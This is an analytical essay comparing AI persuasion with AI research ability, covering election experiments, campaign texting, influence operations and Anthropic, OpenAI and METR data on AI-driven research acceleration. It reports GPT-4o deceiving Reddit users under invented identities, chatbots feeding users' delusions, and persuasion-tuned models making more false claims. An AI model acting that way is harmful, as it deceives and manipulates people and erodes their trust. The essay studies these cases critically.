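Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the midterms, according to an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement from the Michigan Senate race showed well-known left-wing figures in Greek armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse.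 Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought such advertisements failed partly because they were often absurd, whereas true stories told by real people help voters feel connected to a candidate. A programmer in Dallas remembered only that the ones he saw had seemed clearly fake.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the side that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

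These facts count against the advertisements, but they are weak evidence about the skill that the experiments measured. Viewers could not raise an objection and hear an answer, as they could in a conversation. A losing candidate may also have lost by more without his advertising. In any case, a four-point polling error has many possible causes and would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The calculation above allows no more than that for a text campaign with a 1.7% response rate, however persuasive its AI.

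Text canvassing is closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over 1%. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, said that 5–10% of people respond at all and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By his figures, 0.5–2% of recipients get that far. Tadepalli attributes to a campaign the claim that 10–20% of those who reply stay for an hour or more, but that figure also comes from Santalucia, who sells the service. Some of the conversations are evidently intimate. Santalucia described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the agent a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never told anyone. None of these figures measures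 whether anyone changed their vote.

The low response to these texts is also weak evidence against AI in particular, because most people who ignored them were ignoring a message from a person. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies.

#### Influence operations, fraud and sales

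Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report covered five operations and rated each on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts, found by the Midas Project, that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

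The five operations were motivated to persuade and had few scruples, so their failure is better evidence than the failure of an ordinary campaign would be. But that report covers models from 2024 or earlier, which predate the experiments in which AI clearly beat expert persuaders. OpenAI could also describe only the operations it had caught, and operations with real audiences may hide more carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations, which would be a better test of what the experiments measured than unread posts are.

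Fraud and sales have different economics from elections. A campaign must move a noticeable share of a large population, while a swindler can make a living from a few victims, so a reply rate of 1.7% would be excellent for fraud even though it is far too low to swing a district. Hackenburg and colleagues note that scams have historically needed many human workers, and AI could remove that limit. They also cite experimental evidence that AI can get people to make purchases. Criminals and companies have little reason to publish their conversion rates, so the lack of reports that Tadepalli finds significant in politics is less significant here.

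### When people come to the AI

The campaigns tried to reach people who had not asked to hear from them. AI's influence looks stronger in settings where people seek it out and give it their attention.

Some voters now consult chatbots about their ballots. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through the races with ChatGPT. According to the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots did not recognise his race, so he put profiles of himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia for the chatbots to find.

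Johnson spent more time with an AI than any participant in the experiments did. But ChatGPT told him that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may still select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, leaving them more confident without having learned much. This is a kind of influence, but nobody is directing it toward a goal. Experiments would need to test how people who use AI this much would respond if it took a side.

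#### Voters in three countries

In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American part, 2,306 participants rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100 and then talked with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Conversations typically lasted about six minutes, and the researchers told participants they were talking to an AI. CBS News reports that in conversations about policy, the Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris, and the Trump chatbots moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump.

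David Rand, a member of the team, told Marketplace that the effects were "maybe three to four times bigger" than those of a standard political advertisement. Wilkins reports in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters’ Minds, New Research Finds* that about one in 21 participants changed their vote after talking with the Harris chatbot, and one in 35 after talking with the Trump chatbot. These were intentions stated some months before polling day, and the researchers could not observe how participants actually voted.

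The shifts are much smaller than the 12.9 points on policy questions in Britain. The conversations were shorter, the models older and the scales different, but people probably also hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about the state pension age. The smaller shifts support Simon's point that existing opinions are hard to change, though the study also shows that AI can move some people on a subject they care about even when they know they are talking to an AI. The study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI persuades better than people do. Its participants were also recruited, so it does not settle what happens when nobody arranges the conversation.

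#### The Zurich test on Reddit

Researchers from Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers ran accounts there and had GPT-4o write the replies. According to Linch, the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds.

OpenAI had put the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile in its own evaluation, in which contractors rated the quality of its forum-style arguments against human ones. If ability follows a bell curve, the 78th percentile is about 0.8 standard deviations above average and the 98th about 2.1, so the gap is large. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary tests don't bring out models' full persuasive ability.

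However, the two tests measured different things and used different human baselines. A contractor who rates an argument may admire it without changing her mind, and may also miss what would move the person who wrote the original post. The Reddit accounts also had an advantage that an honest person lacks, because they used false identities: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

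The ethical objections are serious. The users had not consented, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. People who discuss sexual violence with someone they believe is a fellow victim may say things they would never tell a research team, and they can be hurt when they learn the truth. The deception also damages the forum, which works only if people believe one another. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so it never received the scrutiny that publication would have brought.

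Linch calls the study unethical and unfair, but he argues that this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI to gain power illegitimately won't ask for consent either. He is right that a test that forbids lying can understate what an unscrupulous user could do. But the study took place where people go to have their views challenged, usually by amateurs. It shows that AI can still persuade people outside a paid survey when they are already listening.

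#### Attachment and delusion

Some chatbot users have changed far more than their answers on a rating scale. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested at losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The same month, *The New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

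The weekly figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because people who are already unwell use chatbots too. The individual cases are harder to dismiss, since the long transcripts show beliefs growing during the conversation. But a chatbot that agrees with everything a lonely or excited person proposes is not steering them toward a conclusion that anyone chose. A canvasser has the different task of persuading a reluctant stranger to support a particular policy. The cases do establish that text alone can strongly influence a few people over weeks of contact, which the experiments could not have detected because they used single conversations. They are more like the companion program that *Risks from AI persuasion* imagined, which would have a partner's influence, than like a debate.

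### Why the lead shrinks outside the laboratory

Limited access and attention explain much of the gap. Accounts and verification systems restrict whom an AI can contact, and most of the people it does contact ignore it. In 2024 an AI phone service made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes for Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate in Ohio. According to Diemer, quoted in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice call itself an AI volunteer. Yet Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI, and many of them shifted their views. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Knowing that the speaker is a machine seems to reduce people's willingness to listen more than it reduces the persuasive effect on those who do listen.

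Most political messages are shorter than a conversation with an AI, but a short message can still have much of the effect. Simon describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. The written message therefore had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect or slightly more. However, people in that experiment had agreed to read the message, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

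Campaigns have also deployed AI in ways that limit its main advantage, the amount it can write. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting platform Convos, told KERA News that his company guides its bots to say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. The bots discuss only material the campaign has supplied. Vector has a second bot check each answer, which delays replies, and has trained its agents in deep canvassing, a method built on long and sympathetic listening. Wilkins reports that such methods worked much less well for the chatbots in the election research than simply listing claims. The campaigns have good reasons for their choices, since a long message from an unknown number looks like spam and an invented fact can become a scandal. But these choices leave their AI with roughly the same handicap as the one that only tied with the coached debaters.

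Adoption has also been slow. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns were still experimenting. In 2024, three companies told reporters that campaigns would buy their AI tools only if the public never found out. But adoption can speed up quickly, and Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI advertisements to be as good as any in history by 2028.

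The remaining possibility is that AI is not very good at the parts of persuasion that come before and after the argument, such as getting attention and keeping trust. If getting attention is part of the skill, as it is in Linch's definition, then an AI that fails to get a hearing has failed to persuade. Great persuaders succeeded in large part because people wanted to listen to them and went on trusting them for years. The experiments paired strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that AI's lead may not hold against someone the audience already knows. But a spam filter that blocks an AI doesn't measure its skill, and a human stranger with the same phone list might get no more replies than the AI did.

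A fair field test would randomly assign voters to AI canvassers, human canvassers or no canvassing, then survey all of them months later, including those who never replied. The campaign figures include no such comparison, so they cannot show whether AI does better or worse than people in the field. The broad bar requires AI to out-persuade the best humans. On present evidence it has not done so, since an average effect of 1.9 points after some months, among people who agreed to take part, is far below that bar.

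### A lesson for research?

Tadepalli argues that much depends on whether AI's progress on tasks that are easy to check spreads to tasks that are hard to check. Persuasion is one of the few hard-to-check skills for which both experiments and real-world results exist. If AI looks superhuman in the experiments but weak in the real world, he suggests expecting less from it on the harder-to-check parts of other work, including AI research.

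Whether AI research will show a similar gap between experiments and everyday life depends on what causes the gap in persuasion. AI persuaders are held back mainly by the difficulty of reaching people and keeping their attention, since a voter can put the phone down. An AI doing research inside a company faces no close equivalent, because people who want it to succeed give it the data and machines it needs. If these obstacles explain nearly all of the gap in persuasion, we can learn little from it about research.

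The comparison is better for whatever part of the gap comes from a lack of skill. A persuader with lasting influence decides whom to approach and when, notices when a message is failing, and builds a reputation over years. Choosing a research question and pursuing it through months of ambiguous results takes similar judgment, and in both cases any score comes too late to train on. The field evidence hardly tests this judgment in AI, because in the cases above people chose the targets, set the instructions and usually sent the first message. Tadepalli's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI that meets the task bar will also meet the full research bar, but it is not yet evidence that AI will stall between them.

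## How good AI systems are at AI research

AI research involves choosing a question, designing an experiment to answer it, writing and running the code, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. AI systems now outperform skilled people at some of these tasks and are well behind them at others.

Evidence on how good AI systems are at AI research comes mostly from the AI companies themselves, whereas outside researchers ran the main experiments on persuasion. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this evidence "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Most of the figures here are therefore Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements of their own work. The main outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

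### The steps of research

AI has advanced furthest at writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, though not all agreed.

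Running experiments means starting jobs, watching them and repairing them when they crash. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that fewer researchers with failing experiments came to teams' office hours during 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. On CORE-Bench, a test in which AI must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

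By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. This figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The agents aren't necessarily stuck, since an engineer with six sessions open can attend to only one at a time.

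AI can also design experiments, at least when someone has given it a goal and a way to measure success. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The score was

*share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

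Results are measured by how much of the gap they recover between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The AI agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

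The agents worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a normal week, so the comparison was uneven. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. Agents that try many ideas against a fixed score may find one that works on the small test but on little else. People, not the agents, also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Interpretation is harder to score because the right reading of a result may not become clear for months. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Finding the cause of a crash also takes some interpretation, but the diagnosis is confirmed when the crashes stop. There is no similar confirmation for a reading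 of a puzzling experimental result, and Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which results to trust.

OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When it sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using a classification from the research organisation Epoch AI, every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. That share probably understates AI's part in planning, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it.

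### Judging what to do next

Anthropic has tried to measure how well AI models make a researcher's day-to-day decisions about what to do next. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better step. It chose the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

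Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so it was not very impressive that the models' suggestions won half the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough calculation. If a share *q* of a researcher's choices are poor, and a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest, its overall share of wins is

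*0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)*

This is more than half only if *q* is above about 0.68, so by this estimate the model would have better judgement than the researcher only if the researcher chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The calculation is crude because it sorts all choices into good and bad and gives trivial choices the same weight as crucial ones. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only guess how the model's would have. That would favour the AI in the first set and the researcher in the second, so the true rates may be closer together than 64% and 20%.

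### Tasks with a score

AI looks much stronger where a program can score the work. Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

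AI therefore overtook the researcher on this task within those eleven months. The factor of 52 is a poor measure of its lead because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading the factor as a speed-up of real training. The human figure also represents a day's work at most, and someone with a month might find many of the same improvements.

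The start-up Recursive reports similar results for a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the outcome to choose the next experiment. According to Clark, Recursive claimed records on three tasks: training a small language model as well as possible on a small computing budget, training one to a set standard as fast as possible, and making low-level programs for AI chips run close to the hardware's limits. The second, the NanoGPT Speedrun, is an open contest in which entrants build on one another's code, so its record is harder to beat than the result of one researcher's day of work. Recursive says its system does especially well when the goal is well-defined, measurable and quick to evaluate many times.

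Mathematics has much harder questions with equally definite answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's results included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per question. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, 2026).

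If most of these proofs are right, AI can do much more than tune code to run faster, because a long proof requires many choices about which approach to try. But mathematicians had already posed the open problems, and a correct proof settles them. AI researchers usually have to find their own questions, and their experiments are seldom as conclusive as a proof.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

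Results on single tasks don't add up to a general measure of ability. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at one. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)*

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *k* is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and *k* is 0.6. It would complete about 82% of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour and about 30% of those that take 48 hours.

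Anthropic gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, two years later. It puts the current doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven in the earlier trend. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unaided for 12 hours, or that it can do every job that takes a person that long.

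METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because the fitted curve needs failures to determine the horizon. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 100 hours fit the results about equally well. METR could solve this with longer tasks, but foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that these are increasingly expensive to build and validate. Just to time a two-week task, METR would have to pay skilled people for two weeks each. METR cannot use the time horizon to rank the newest models until it has such tasks.

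### How much of the whole job AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

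A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A rating model from the same family may miss the same faults as the model it rates. The records also probably capture written work better than the thinking that preceded it. The rise from 1% to 26% may overstate the underlying change, since a modest improvement can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once.

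Even at 100%, AL4 would not meet the full research bar, because a person would still write each prompt. AL5 comes closer because it includes identifying the problem. But a system could work at AL5 and still do poor research, so autonomy alone is not enough to meet the bar.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

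OpenAI's own data show how much direction the intern needs. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for instance, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI counts anything from a brief correction to saving a failing task as an intervention, without separating them. It also measured success only where it could establish the true outcome, so the data probably overrepresent tasks with clear answers.

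Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to the whole research process. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. The agents fell short even though they didn't have to choose the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to please, but they also know better than almost anyone what a good answer would look like.

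### Whether AI has made research faster

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's main conclusion, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

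The main public evidence is an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

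Anthropic's own published figures had been lower. A report it published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model in September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5. The card for the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. With estimates this uncertain, the difference between 1.5 and 2 is weak evidence that anything changed in the autumn.

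METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and most of that to AI helping people rather than working alone. Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details could show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

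Anthropic's staff report far larger effects on their own work. In a March poll of 130 researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated around twelve times as much on average. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

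A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, explains how both figures could be roughly right. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)*

With *s* at 12, the overall speed-up is 2 when *f* is about 0.55, meaning AI does slightly over half the work twelve times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If AI did that share instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2. This is an illustration, not a model of Anthropic, but it shows why the slow steps come to matter most. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

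The acceleration measures what people and AI achieve together. A company can double its pace with AI that is much less capable than its best researchers, as long as the AI takes over enough of the routine work. METR cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

### Research against its two bars

AI has passed the task bar on short tasks with clear scores. It did so on Anthropic's training-code task between May 2025 and April 2026, a period that overlaps with the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders. The evidence is weaker for tasks that take several days. OpenAI's description of its intern includes some of those, but its announcement has no head-to-head comparison of agents and skilled researchers, and its agents often need help with work that takes a person less than a day.

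AI has not passed the full research bar. People at both companies still choose the research questions, and Anthropic found no work that Claude does with full autonomy. Anthropic's models also usually did worse than researchers who were on the right track.

Anthropic argues that AI's lack of good judgment about which problems to work on may matter less than it seems. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design that current language models use, arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to think that AI can greatly speed up research without that judgment, but not that it is closer to the full research bar, which requires making better choices than the best researchers do. Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, accepts that AI systems do not yet show the kind of creativity that changes a field's direction.

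The gap may still close quickly. On the moments when researchers had gone astray, the score of Anthropic's best model rose from 51% to 64% in five months, and the company expects that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. But none of these tests had an AI choose a question that deserves a year of work, and a model can get better at spotting other people's wrong turns without learning to make that choice.

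## Which of the two skills is easier to train

How soon AI closes the remaining gaps in persuasion and research depends partly on how easily developers can train each skill. Reinforcement learning works best when a model can make many attempts and get a reliable score for each one. This is possible for well-defined research tasks but mostly not for persuasion. Even so, AI passed the bar for conversational persuasion at about the same time as the bar for those tasks.

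### The two training loops

To train a model for research tasks, a developer might start with a programming problem and a set of tests. The model attempts the problem several times, say eight. A program runs each solution against the tests and gives it 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

*advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation*

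If two of the eight solutions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is 0.43. Each passing solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write solutions like the passing ones and less likely to write solutions like the failing ones. The same loop works for mathematical proofs that a program can check. Someone has to write the problem and the tests, but after that the model can make a thousand attempts without taking up anyone's time.

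To train persuasion the same way, a developer would recruit a person and ask what she thinks about an issue. The model would talk with her for a quarter of an hour, and she would answer the same questions again. The shift in her answers would be the score. But the algorithm would have nothing suitable to compare that score with, because the developer cannot run eight attempts on the same woman from the same starting point. After the first conversation, she has heard the arguments and may have changed her mind. Eight attempts therefore need eight people, some more stubborn or less attentive than others, so much of the variation in the scores comes from the listeners rather than from what the model wrote.

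### What it costs to detect a small improvement

The 2026 experiments give an idea of how much the scores vary. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that coaching made elite debaters 1.0 points more persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The debaters held 1,030 conversations before the coaching and 1,081 after it. If the conversations were independent and equally variable, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

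*SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)*

Here σ is the spread between conversations that remains after adjusting for people's starting opinions and the other factors in the statistical model. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the standard error is 1.5/1.96, or about 0.77. The square root is 0.0435, so σ is roughly 18 points, which is larger than the average effect of talking with the AI.

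Now suppose a developer has two versions of a model and wants to know whether the new one is more persuasive by δ points. The number of conversations needed for each version is

*n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. With σ at 18 and δ at 1, *n* is about 5,000, so testing both versions takes about 10,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each and £12 an hour, roughly what participants earned in the 2026 experiments, the participants' time would cost £28,000. Detecting an improvement of half a point would take four times as many conversations.

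This calculation assumes that the new participants vary as much as the old ones and that no conversation affects another. In the experiments, the same debaters held many conversations and many participants came back, so 18 points is an effective spread rather than a direct measurement. The figure of 5,000 is only a rough guide to scale.

Research scores vary too. If a model passes half of its programming tests, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% would take about 39,000 attempts per version by the same formula. But those attempts take only computing time, and a developer can run both versions on identical problems, which removes much of the variation. So persuasion is harder to train mainly because each attempt takes a person's time and no one can repeat it under the same conditions.

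The cost is also a bigger obstacle for a university than for an AI company. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. By the formula above, that is enough for about 3,000 comparisons between two versions. Training also doesn't require a statistically significant result at every step, because an algorithm can learn from many noisy scores whose errors average out.

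### What training for persuasion has achieved

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested several ways of making models more persuasive. Their three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025 covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after a conversation, as in the 2026 experiments, but all the persuaders were AI. They report 76,977 participants. Simon's figure of just over 42,000 for the same research presumably counts each person once.

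| Change | Gain in persuasive impact, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, not distinguishable from zero |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (developers' own models) | 0.6 |
| Prompting for facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

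The second to fourth rows of the table come from the experiments on training models to persuade. In one method, the researchers trained open models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had almost no effect on persuasiveness.

The other method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict from the dialogue so far how much the participant's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the impact of the smallest open model they trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The paper's headline figure for training,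 a gain of up to 51%, is large partly because the starting point was low.

On the developers' own models, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose between. They consider their results a lower bound on what training can achieve, since the reward model could only choose among replies written under the same prompt. It also left the persuading model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning could have taught that model to write replies it would not otherwise have produced.

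The largest difference in persuasiveness between two models of about the same size came from OpenAI's training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only about 3.2 points. OpenAI does not publish enough about its methods for outsiders to tell whether it trained for persuasion or whether the gain was a side effect of something else.

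#### The cost in accuracy

The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. Prompting it for facts and evidence reduced the share further, from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Imitating persuasive conversations raised accuracy by about 5 points, though it hardly affected persuasion.

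The researchers told one model to use fabricated information to test whether falsehood itself persuades. The model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used the data to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, which combined the best models, prompts and training. These moved people 15.9 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed with the policy 26.5 points. The AI made 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

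A training score based only on opinion change doesn't penalize those errors. A developer could add a penalty, because programs can check the accuracy of claims, which is one part of honest persuasion. The researchers' automated fact-checker gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Training without recruiting people

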